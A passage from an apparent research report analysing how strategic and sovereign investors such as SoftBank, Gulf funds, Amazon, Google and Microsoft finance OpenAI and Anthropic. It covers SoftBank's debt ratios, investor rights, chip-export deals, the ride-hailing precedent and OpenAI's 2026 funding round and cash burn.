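The rent is a side benefit, and it gives SoftBank a reason ordinary shareholders lack to keep OpenAI in business. But SoftBank has had to spend heavily to get it. It lost $3.7 billion on advance payments for data centre equipment after its plans changed, including in Ohio, though it may recover up to $2.1 billion through future purchases. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said SoftBank bought before settling the final specifications because competition for power equipment was fierce.

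SoftBank's energy business has also given warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, as incentives in data centre leases. It valued them at about $6.5 billion at the end of June. OpenAI presumably holds many of them, in which case SoftBank is giving its tenant a discount, much as AMD did for its chip customer.

### What a fall in OpenAI would do

Investment companies often measure their debt by loan-to-value, which is net debt divided by the value of what they own:

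loan-to-value = L / V.

SoftBank reported net debt of about $67 billion on 30 June, or 13% of its $512 billion in holdings. It promises to keep that ratio below 25% in normal times and below 35% in an emergency.

If OpenAI lost half its value, SoftBank's $89.6 billion stake would fall by $44.8 billion. SoftBank's total holdings would then be worth $467 billion, and its loan-to-value ratio would rise to only 14.3%. Arm's share price has a much larger effect on the ratio, which would reach 22% if Arm's shares also halved.

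But SoftBank's position has weakened since June. It recalculated the value of its holdings using share prices on 5 August, after Arm had fallen by more than a fifth, and got about $438 billion. The second column below starts from that figure and adds the $20 billion that SoftBank paid OpenAI in July and October, assuming it borrowed all of that money and bought nothing else.

| | As reported for 30 June | August prices and later payments |
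|---|---|---|
| Before any further fall | 13% | 19% |
| OpenAI falls by half | 14% | 22% |
| Arm also falls by half | 22% | 32% |

On these assumptions, SoftBank could absorb a 50% fall in OpenAI's value without exceeding its normal loan-to-value limit, but if Arm's value then also fell by 20%, the ratio would reach 25%.

SoftBank's measure also makes its debt look smaller than some other measures do. It subtracts loans secured by SoftBank's shares in Arm and its Japanese phone company from both its debt and the value of its holdings. This is partly fair, because those lenders can take only the pledged shares. But including these loans, and counting in full some bonds that SoftBank treats as half equity, would have raised the June ratio to about 18.5%.

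A low ratio doesn't guarantee that a company has cash, either. SoftBank can't easily sell OpenAI shares until the lab goes public, and selling a lot of Arm shares would push down their price. At the end of June it had about $14 billion in cash, other liquid investments and unused credit. That covered two years of bond repayments, as its policy requires, but was less than half of what SoftBank had promised OpenAI in February.

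### The cost of insuring its debt

In a credit default swap, a buyer pays a yearly premium and the seller covers the loss if a borrower defaults. Traders quote the premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At 585 basis points, insuring $10 million of SoftBank's debt costs $585,000 a year.

The premium on five-year insurance against a SoftBank default was 432 basis points on 20 October, a four-year high, according to 황 (2026), in *[일본 특징주] 소프트뱅크 CDS 프리미엄 432bp…4년 만에 최고*. It was above 500 on 25 November and about 585 on 5 December, according to Bloomberg data cited by Faisal (2026), in *SoftBank's Credit Risk Hits Its Highest Since 2009 as OpenAI Growth Stalls*.

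If sellers expect to recover 40% of the debt after a default, a premium of 5.85% implies a chance of default of about 10% a year, or 40% over five years. A premium of 432 basis points (4.32%) implies about 31% over five years. The true chances are probably lower because sellers also charge for taking the risk. Some buyers may also be using SoftBank's swaps to bet against OpenAI, which has no listed shares to short.

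SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on 14 September, after OpenAI's chief executive ruled out a listing in 2026, and by 7.3% on 9 October, according to 凤凰网's *软银单日暴跌7%，孙正义千亿豪赌遭市场投票* (2026). 凤凰网's *软银信用风险创2009年以来新高，压垮它的是OpenAI* (2026) reports that by early December they were about 60% below their June peak. News that OpenAI's revenue had stalled triggered the latest fall, though some investors also blamed a wider loss of confidence in AI.

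This makes SoftBank's next loan more expensive, though it doesn't raise the interest on its existing fixed-rate bonds. SoftBank will need to keep borrowing if it wants to keep investing at its 2026 pace.

### The approach to the Gulf

In October the Financial Times reported that Son was seeking up to $100 billion from Gulf investors and had spoken to senior people in the Emirates. The proposed fund would buy companies and improve them with AI and robotics, according to Tom's Hardware's *SoftBank seeks $100 billion for AI-refined projects from Middle Eastern investors*. It would therefore not directly pay for OpenAI shares or SoftBank's debts, although the timing made the talks look like a search for rescue money. Рождественская (2026), in *FT*, notes that the talks could come to nothing.

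Son has raised money this way before. The SoftBank technology fund that PIF agreed in 2016 to back was his first Vision Fund, which raised about $100 billion in 2017, partly from Mubadala. A new fund could spread his risks and bring in fees, but it would compete with OpenAI for Gulf money, because OpenAI was seeking investment from Emirati funds at the same time.

### What Son did in 2022

SoftBank has been through one severe technology slump since it became mainly an investment company. Its investments lost ¥3.43 trillion in the year to March 2022 and ¥0.84 trillion the following year, according to SoftBank Group's *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026). The second loss would have been far larger without gains on Alibaba shares. Son said SoftBank would play defence, and its Vision Funds approved only about $600 million of new investments between April and June 2022, down from $20.6 billion a year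 earlier.

SoftBank also sold much of its Alibaba stake and reduced its debt. Its loan-to-value ratio fell from 20.4% in March 2022 to 11% a year later. Son stopped before the ratio reached SoftBank's 25% limit, so his own rules evidently did not force him to.

That is the best evidence that Son's enthusiasm has limits, but stopping would be harder now. In 2022 SoftBank had stakes in hundreds of young companies, and refusing more money to one of them put little of its own wealth at risk. Refusing to help OpenAI in a crisis could endanger a stake that SoftBank values at about $110 billion, as well as the tenant for its largest data centres. SoftBank also no longer has a large Alibaba stake to sell. Its Arm shares are the obvious substitute, but Arm is central to Son's AI plans and the shares already back about $25 billion of loans.

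SoftBank's treatment of the office-rental company WeWork is closer to that situation. In 2019, after stock market investors had rejected WeWork's planned listing, SoftBank agreed to a rescue worth up to $9.5 billion. The following spring, with its own shares under pressure, it withdrew a $3 billion part of the deal that would have bought out existing shareholders. SoftBank kept WeWork going well after other investors lost interest, but the company went bankrupt in 2023.

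### The October payment

SoftBank paid OpenAI another $10 billion in October 2026, when its shares had already fallen sharply. The payment is weak evidence of the patience that the first view of strategic money predicts, because SoftBank had promised the money in February and would have broken its word by refusing. The price was also attractive enough that an investor who wanted only returns could have paid. Reuters' sources said a new round would value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, which would make SoftBank's last $10 billion of shares worth nearly $15 billion if that figure excluded the new money. SoftBank also paid before the worst of the strain, since the insurance premium did not pass 500 basis points until late November.

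SoftBank kept funding OpenAI because of a promise it had made eight months earlier, when lenders were eager. The payment is therefore better evidence of how contracts bind investors than of Son's patience.

SoftBank's motives fit the view that these investors want returns, although Son's estimate of those returns is unusually high. Yet its money has probably prolonged the race, as the first view predicts. SoftBank supplied a quarter of OpenAI's largest round, partly by borrowing from people who might not have funded the lab directly. Investors who are optimistic about returns and able to borrow can prolong the race without expecting much of a side benefit.

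The third view is the better guide to what SoftBank could do next. SoftBank has kept every promise to OpenAI so far, but it is becoming less able to make new ones as OpenAI's prospects worsen. At August prices, borrowing another $30 billion to buy OpenAI shares would raise SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio from 19% to 24%, leaving almost no room for a fall in the value of either OpenAI or Arm.

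## What influence the money buys and whether it speeds up the labs

SoftBank supplied a quarter of the money in OpenAI's largest round, but funding a lab does not necessarily give an investor control over its work. Anthropic's biggest outside shareholders have no ordinary voting rights. Strategic backers have gained more through contracts, which give them rights to sell a lab's models or let them hold back money until the lab meets a target. The Gulf states have also gained permission to import American chips.

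### Shares without votes

Nobody outside Anthropic can outvote its founders. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Holders of ordinary Class A shares divide the other 49.9%. Most strategic partners hold Class N shares, which earn as much as Class A shares but carry no votes except where the law requires them.

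Zinner explains that the general vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but the suppliers have no say. Nvidia still invested $10 billion at the listing for 0.91% of the company, according to capefearadvisors' reading of the final prospectus.

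Some investors also have limits on how much they can own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that if Google's purchase at the listing had taken it past a contractual threshold, part of the money would have become a loan.

Amazon's limit applies to its convertible notes, which it can exchange for 1.84 billion Class N shares at about $3.37 each. At the listing, 293 million of those shares became available to it. The rest of the debt became new notes that can convert at the end of any quarter, but only while Amazon owns less than 12% of Anthropic. Shares it had bought separately took it to 14.6%, so it can't convert the new notes for now. If the limit counts all outstanding shares, Amazon's stake would fall to 12% if it sold about a sixth of its holding or Anthropic issued about a fifth more shares.

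Amazon could have waived the limit but chose not to, perhaps because it prefers to look like a minority investor while competition officials are watching. More Class N shares would not have given it votes anyway.

### Money that arrives in stages

Nolan (2026) reports that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026. Google can make $30 billion of that depend on revenue targets. Part of Amazon's promised funding for Anthropic depends on computing capacity, and EconoTimes reports that $15 billion of Amazon's commitment was still available at the end of June.

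These conditions reward growth, but by less than the headline amounts suggest, because the lab gives up shares in return for the money. Suppose an investor will give a lab $10 billion for shares worth $10 billion if it reaches a revenue target, while other investors would demand shares worth $11 billion for the same cash. Reaching the target is worth $1 billion to the lab, so it should spend no more than that on price cuts or a hurried release to reach it. If no one else would invest and the lab would lose a project worth $6 billion without the money, it should spend up to $6 billion.

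Milestones therefore put the most pressure on labs with the fewest alternatives. Anthropic is not one of them, because it has a large cash reserve. Its listing also removed some of the conditions, because Google and AMD paid part of their promised money early.

A revenue target may not speed up research, because a lab trying to reach it might move computers from training new models to serving customers. Amazon's conditional $35 billion for OpenAI is closer to a reward for racing, since reaching a technological milestone would release the money. A stock market listing would also release it.

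SoftBank used a funding condition to change OpenAI's legal form. Under the $40 billion deal of March 2025, SoftBank could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure as a more conventional company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. The new structure made later fundraising easier but did not oblige OpenAI to work faster.

Strategic investors can also use their position to get a lower price. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon invested in April at a valuation of $350 billion, when other investors had offered to invest at more than $800 billion. At $800 billion, Amazon's $5 billion of shares would have been worth about $11.4 billion. An investor seeking only returns would have bought on those terms, so the investment was not a subsidy. Anthropic signed its ten-year cloud contract with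 Amazon the same month. It may have accepted the low price because it needed the compute, which would mean Amazon's bargaining power came more from its computing capacity than from its cash.

### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI bought it broader rights than any investor has at Anthropic. Many of those rights were to last until OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that can do most work as well as people can. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured, and again in April 2026.

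| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cloud contracts | Microsoft could match rival offers | OpenAI free to choose | OpenAI free to choose |
| Selling access to models through other clouds | Mostly barred | Mostly barred until AGI | Allowed |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive until AGI | Exclusive until AGI, but runs to 2032 | Not exclusive, runs to 2032 |
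| OpenAI's payments from revenue | Until AGI | Until AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | No effect on payments |
| Microsoft building AGI alone | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed |

Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, a stake worth about $135 billion, according to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft Locks In OpenAI Partnership Through 2032*. OpenAI put Microsoft's earlier stake at 32.5%, excluding the effect of recent funding rounds.

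The old contract gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach AGI, or to declare that it had, because its payments to Microsoft would then end. Press reports put those payments at 20% of revenue, so ending them would save about $8 billion a year at OpenAI's late 2026 revenue. The expert panel made a premature announcement less useful. The April terms removed the incentive, because payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in OpenAI's words. Directions on Microsoft (2026) interprets this as the end of the AGI clause.

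The restriction on Microsoft's own work probably slowed the race, since it discouraged one of the world's richest companies from competing at the frontier. The Decoder calls its removal a significant shift, and within weeks Microsoft announced a team to build what it called humanist superintelligence. An investor that gives up rights over one lab may therefore become another contender.

### Chips in exchange for investment

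The main political benefit the Gulf states seek is access to advanced American chips. In March 2025 the Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later, the two governments agreed on a five-gigawatt campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi. Washington would allow far more chip exports, and the Emirates would finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Early reports described a limit of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the Emirates.

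OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank joined G42 in the first project on the campus, a one-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

The chips came slowly. American officials approved a first batch in October 2025, after the Emirates had made plans for matching investment, but only for American companies' sites. In November they let G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, enough to fill only a few percent of the planned campus. That same week, the Saudi crown prince raised his country's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

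In January 2026 Qatar and the Emirates joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and the materials used to make them. Washington has approved chip exports in instalments, which gives Gulf governments a reason to keep investing.

Under the test R + S ≥ I, a licence is a side benefit only if the investment helps to obtain it. Suppose chips that cost $10 billion would be worth $12 billion to Abu Dhabi, and Washington will release them only if Abu Dhabi invests $10 billion in America. Abu Dhabi should then accept a loss of up to $2 billion on that investment. But the 2025 agreement rewards spending on data centres. Buying shares in a lab may help less in obtaining a licence, particularly if MGX buys them from another investor on the stock market.

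Abu Dhabi has other ways to please the White House. MGX paid for its $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance with digital dollars issued by World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family. World Liberty announced this two weeks before the chip agreement. The New York Times investigated both deals and found no evidence that either side had explicitly traded one for the other.

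The campus would speed up the labs most if they were short of electricity rather than chips, because Abu Dhabi can power new sites quickly.

### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

The American Bazaar notes that Anthropic had once refused Saudi money. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In a leaked message of July 2025, he told staff that Anthropic needed Gulf capital and would seek it from the Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his explanation that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, calls the decision an ethical reversal.

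Amodei wanted money from investors who would have no power over the company. According to the text WIRED obtained, he worried that the hope of investment in later rounds could give these governments some influence anyway, and that the largest sums might come with other requests. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to any such requests.

Qatar's fund joined a round that September, and MGX invested in February 2026. By May, Anthropic (2026) listed MGX among its significant investors. MGX then bought ordinary Class A shares in the public offering, so it can vote, unlike Amazon. But even if all its shares carry votes, its stake of about 1.5% gives it only about 1% of the vote.

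The known amounts from the Gulf are small compared with the rest of Anthropic's funding, so the company probably needed this money less than Amodei had expected, though several amounts are undisclosed.

### Owning shares in several rivals

MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's parent, SpaceX, so it doesn't gain when one of them takes business from another. Economists call this common ownership, and some argue that it weakens competition.

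Suppose lab A can spend $4 billion to release a model sooner. The release would bring A $10 billion, of which $8 billion would come at lab B's expense. A's other shareholders want it to go ahead, because A gains $6 billion overall. An investor with 1% of each lab does not, because the two labs together lose $2 billion. If k is the investor's percentage of B divided by its percentage of A, the investor gains only if

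10 − 4 − 8k > 0,

or k < 0.75. An investor with a much larger stake in A than in B would still want the faster release.

The best-known evidence comes from American airlines, many of which have the same large fund managers as shareholders. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that this common ownership made tickets 3% to 7% more expensive. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data and found no such effect. They concluded that the original result came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines. In a study of breakfast cereals, Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson also found that prices fitted ordinary competition better than they fitted an effect of common ownership.

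Critics ask how a fund manager with a small stake could make an airline raise its fares. Miguel Antón and colleagues suggested one way in 2023, when they found that executives' pay depended less on their own company's performance where rivals had more owners in common. Shareholders could therefore weaken competition without ever asking for higher prices, by approving pay that gives managers less reason to compete.

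Drug start-ups resemble AI labs more closely. Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor found in 2023 that venture funds with stakes in competing start-ups held back projects and withheld money at whichever start-up was behind. But venture funds often have a seat on a start-up's board and decide every year or two whether to invest again. MGX's stakes are too small for it to give orders, and it has continued to fund all three labs. If it ever wanted less competition, the easiest way to get it would be to stop funding the weakest lab.

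A supplier can easily gain more from sales than it loses as a common owner. If lab A spent its $4 billion on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia could not have sold them to anyone else, Nvidia would earn about $3 billion in gross profit. If it owned 1% of each lab, it would lose only $20 million on its shares. Google has a stronger reason than Nvidia to want a slower race, because it owns 13.4% of Anthropic. For every dollar of value that Gemini takes from Claude, Google loses about 13 cents on that stake and keeps the other 87.

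### When investors have pressed a lab

There are few documented cases of an investor pressing a frontier lab to change its pace. Zinner points out that suppliers' contractual rights over Anthropic are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

The clearest demand for speed came from a donor, Elon Musk, who had funded OpenAI early on and left its board in 2018. In an email that December, which OpenAI later published, he told its leaders that it would be irrelevant next to Google without far more resources and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI set up a for-profit company in March 2019 and took Microsoft's first $1 billion that July, though its leaders had already wanted more money before Musk's email.

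Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-4. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on some users of its Bing search engine in India before the two companies' joint safety board had approved it. The New York Times reported the test in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and he returned within five days. The offer was powerful because Microsoft had the computers and the money to continue the work elsewhere. The board had accused Altman of not being candid, so the dispute was not clearly about the speed of development.

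Anthropic's investors pressed the company over its safety limits in early 2026. It had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon moved to declare it a supply-chain risk. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that investors urged executives to resolve the dispute, partly because they feared for sales to business customers. Some blamed Amodei for antagonising officials, though some accepted that he could not appear to surrender without alienating staff and customers.

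Amazon gave Anthropic little public support. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the dispute came up when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met the defense secretary. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side. A trade group that includes Amazon did write to the Pentagon in support of Anthropic, without naming it. Anthropic kept both limits, so any pressure from its investors failed.

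Three months later, Amazon may have helped to slow Anthropic down. According to a person familiar with the matter, Jassy was among several technology leaders who warned senior officials about security risks in Anthropic's newest models (Sultan, Nellis and Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*). On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off worldwide. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

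AI Central's *Investor and Informant* says that Amazon triggered the shutdown, which is more than the Reuters account supports. Amazon's motive is unclear. It sells models that compete with Claude, but it also earns fees on Claude and has its own systems to protect from hackers. The order mainly delayed customers, although it also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from working on the two models. A company of Amazon's size could have reached the same officials without owning part of Anthropic.

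## Whether strategic money steps in when other investors hold back

OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise $30 billion and had collected about $11 billion by early December. Investors from the Emirates apparently supplied the largest part, and there was no sign of new money from the cloud and chip companies that had supplied most of its previous round. The three views disagree about whether strategic investors will pay when financial investors hesitate, and this is the closest case so far to that situation. But the round is still open, and OpenAI was not short of cash. Ride-hailing companies faced a similar situation in the 2010s, and the results of their contest are known.

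### Ride-hailing from 2014 to 2019

Uber and its rivals often charged less for a ride than it cost them to provide, each hoping to outlast the others. Uber's operating losses from 2016 to 2018 totaled about $10.1 billion. Saudi Arabia's fund, PIF, invested $3.5 billion in Uber in June 2016, enough to cover about 14 months of losses at that year's rate. SoftBank backed several competing companies. By 2019 it and its Vision Fund had invested about $12 billion in Didi in China, $7.7 billion in Uber and $3 billion in Grab in Southeast Asia. It also had a large stake in Ola in India.

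| Contest | SoftBank's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Didi and Kuaidi, China | Led a $600m round for Kuaidi in January 2015 | Merged the next month |
| Didi and Uber, China | Held shares in Didi only | Uber sold its business to Didi in August 2016 |
| Grab and Uber, Southeast Asia | Large shareholder in both from January 2018 | Uber sold its business to Grab in March 2018 |
| Ola and Uber, India | Large shareholder in both | Both kept competing |
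| Didi and Uber, Latin America | Large shareholder in both | Didi arrived in 2018 and both kept competing |

Uber lost about $2 billion in China in two years before it gave up. PIF had invested in Uber only two months earlier, and its money could have paid for a much longer fight. But Didi had just raised about $7 billion and could clearly keep going too, which in the war-of-attrition model gives a firm reason to leave at once. Didi also gave Uber a stake of nearly 18% in return for leaving, an incentive that the simple model doesn't include.

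Financial investors lost some confidence in Uber in 2017, when scandals led its chief executive to resign and several mutual funds marked down their shares by as much as 15%. SoftBank then stepped in, leading a group that bought into the company, but only $1.25 billion of the group's money went to Uber. That was less than four months of its losses that year, so the deal funded little of Uber's competition with its rivals. The rest of the money went to employees and early investors, who sold at about 30% below the price of Uber's previous round.

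SoftBank also seems to have wanted less competition. In January 2018 Rajeev Misra, who ran its Vision Fund, said publicly that Uber should concentrate on markets such as the United States, Europe and Latin America. Two months later Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab for a 27.5% stake in Grab. Singapore's competition authority found that fares, net of discounts, rose 10% to 15% after the deal, and fined both companies. SoftBank may not have caused the sale, since Uber's new chief executive was preparing for a stock market listing and had his own reasons to cut losses.

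In India, SoftBank reportedly favoured a merger between Ola and Uber, but Ola's founder wanted to stay independent. Didi used its large cash reserves to challenge Uber in Brazil and Mexico, and some of that cash came from SoftBank, which had invested in Didi after Didi's victory in China. SoftBank could not always stop companies from competing, even when it held large stakes in both.

A lab's investors would find it harder to end a contest the way SoftBank did. SoftBank owned about 15% of Uber and had the right to two board seats, while MGX owns about 1.5% of Anthropic. Uber could also leave one region and keep operating elsewhere, whereas a lab sells much the same model everywhere. A lab could stop training frontier models or merge with a rival, but competition officials would closely examine a merger between two of the leading labs.

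Uber's investors had to be patient. The company went public in May 2019 at $45 a share, less than the roughly $49 PIF had paid three years earlier, and it did not make an annual operating profit until 2023.

### OpenAI's unfilled round

OpenAI reportedly began seeking the $30 billion after delaying its own listing (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*). Normally a lead investor negotiates the price of a round and the others accept it. OpenAI reportedly had no lead investor and offered shares at a price it set itself, valuing the company at about $1.4 trillion before the new money (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*). In early October, Emirati funds including MGX were discussing investing up to $10 billion in total. BlackRock, the University of California's endowment and two existing investors, Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz,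 were also in talks.

By late October OpenAI had lowered the round's valuation to $1.25 trillion. 袁's *孙正义的保险丝快断了* (2026), a Chinese article mainly about SoftBank, attributes the cut to some investors' doubts about the valuation. The fundraising target then fell to $20 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured as First Close Is Expected to Miss* (2026) reported on 31 October that Emirati backers would anchor the round. Investors wired $11 billion on 6 November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

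OpenAI was still looking for the other $9 billion in December. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the company had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. In March, individuals investing through banks had put more than $3 billion into OpenAI.

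No institution has publicly said that it declined. Faisal lists the expected investors as MGX, SoftBank and four financial investors: Coatue, Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. BlackRock, the University of California and Thrive took part in the October talks but are not on the list. They may have dropped out, or the list may be incomplete.

### Did strategic investors fill the gap?

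The Emirati investors approached OpenAI in September to propose a round, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over* (Wheatley, 2026). This looks more like enthusiasm than a rescue, and they may have made the approach before anyone else had refused. An investor hoping to profit when OpenAI goes public might have done the same, and so might a government that wants American chips.

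The UAE investor group seems to have promised less than the $10 billion it discussed. On 6 November, 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, a Chinese news item, reported that the group had promised several billion dollars and would probably be the largest investor in OpenAI's new funding round. SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing investments of hundreds of millions of dollars. If SoftBank invests $500 million, this voluntary investment will be a twentieth of the $10 billion it was obliged to pay in October.

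If strategic money replaces financial money when investors hesitate, its share of a lab's funding should rise. If the Emirati group paid $3 billion to $7 billion of the first $11 billion and SoftBank paid $500 million, strategic and sovereign investors supplied 32% to 68% of the money. That is down from about 91% in OpenAI's March round, counting SoftBank and Amazon's conditional money. The amount they supplied fell far more than their share, from about $111 billion to less than $8 billion. The estimates for the $11 billion would be too low if Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia were among the unnamed investors. Deutscher thinks Microsoft may have taken part, because it had joined at least four earlier rounds.

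Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft had good reasons to stay out of the round even if they would save OpenAI in a crisis. Amazon had already promised OpenAI a further $35 billion, subject to conditions. Nvidia was discussing a guarantee for its data centres, which would help OpenAI without adding to the round. None of them had to worry that OpenAI would soon run out of money. It had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

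The high price makes it harder to say that financial investors refused to fund OpenAI, since many who declined at $1.25 trillion might have invested at $900 billion. The company was asking for 47% more than its March valuation of $852 billion, or about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic listed at about 22 times, with much smaller losses, so an investor who wanted a stake in a leading lab had a cheaper choice that same month.

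Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improved. At $1 trillion, shares bought for $5 billion in November would be worth about $4 billion. An investor who expected that outcome would need a side benefit worth at least $1 billion to justify buying. The Emirates might expect such a benefit. But if Sequoia and Founders Fund paid the same price, as the list of investors suggests they would, the Emiratis may just have shared those firms' optimism.

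The outcome counts against the idea that Gulf investors will pay whatever a lab asks. If Abu Dhabi's funds had been indifferent to price, they could have supplied the whole $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation.

### Revenue that stopped growing

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Annualised revenue projects a recent period's sales over a year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI calculates this figure by counting active subscriptions and adding a forecast of what customers will pay for usage.

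Quarterly revenue can still rise when the annualised figure is flat. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, but its sales were rising, so by the end of September it was earning at a rate of $12.5 billion a quarter. It expects nearly $13 billion in the fourth quarter, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information. The forecast of $105 billion for 2027 is a greater difficulty, because it is more than twice the current annualised rate.

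Sources partly blamed the stall on the weak reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. The company responded that its advertising business was growing quickly and that annualized sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. But according to 박, neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending since then as much as OpenAI had hoped.

The $11 billion reached OpenAI four weeks before the stall became public. The investors may have seen October's sales, but they could not have known that November would be flat too. Whoever supplies the remaining $9 billion will know about both months, so that money would be better evidence of patience than the first $11 billion.

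### How long the money would last

Suppose other investors stopped paying altogether. The time that strategic money could carry a lab depends on how much the strategic investors pay and how fast the lab uses cash. Let M be their money, C the lab's yearly spending and Y its yearly revenue. The money lasts, in months,

12M / (C − Y).

Anthropic is a simple first example, although it does not need a rescue. By Zinner's figures, it must pay $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026. The $10 billion still available from Google would cover a little over seven weeks of that, and AMD's remaining $2.5 billion would add less than two weeks.

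Those figures leave out Anthropic's revenue from customers. In the third quarter it spent about $9.8 billion on compute and still had a positive cash flow of $2.6 billion. If its revenue stayed at that level while the $70.7 billion replaced its existing compute bill of about $39 billion a year, it would be short by about $21 billion a year, and Google's $10 billion would last nearly six months. A rise of a third in revenue would close the gap if Anthropic's other costs did not grow. If revenue instead halved and costs did not fall, the shortfall would be about $55 billion a year, and Google's money would last nine weeks. The roughly $248 billion that Anthropic held after its listing would cover that shortfall for more than four years.

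OpenAI uses cash much faster. It expects its spending to exceed the cash it takes in by $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80% above its earlier forecast. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, but that figure is a poorer guide to cash use because it includes pay in shares.

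The table assumes that each strategic backer makes one more payment equal to what it promised or discussed in 2026. The company amounts come from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which lists $80 billion from Amazon and Nvidia together and $30 billion from SoftBank. The sovereign fund amount is the $10 billion that the Emirati group discussed in October. The table also assumes that OpenAI gets nothing from lenders or financial investors, and it shows OpenAI's existing cash separately.

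The middle column of months uses the 2026 burn of $45 billion. The last column shows the months if 2027 revenue stays at $50 billion instead of reaching $105 billion, while OpenAI spends as planned. Its burn would then be $40 billion plus the $55 billion in missing revenue, or $95 billion.

| Who pays | Amount, $bn | Months at the 2026 burn | Months if revenue stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strategic backers | 120 | 32 | 15 |
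| Cloud and chip companies only | 80 | 21 | 10 |
| Sovereign funds only | 10 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's own cash | 130 | 35 | 16 |

The last column is somewhat too pessimistic, because serving fewer customers would cost less. If OpenAI saved 40 cents for each dollar of missing revenue, it would burn $73 billion, and money from all the strategic backers would last 20 months. The middle column is too optimistic. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so it must be averaging nearly $14 billion in each of the other three. At that pace, it would burn $55 billion a year, and money from all the backers would last 26 months instead of 32.

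Amazon and Nvidia make the most difference. They could fund OpenAI for most of a year even if its revenue stalled, while the Emirati money would last about six weeks. Yet it was the Emiratis who came forward in the autumn of 2026. A Gulf government could pay far more than $10 billion, but MGX, the Emirati fund, planned to invest only about that much in a year across all its companies.

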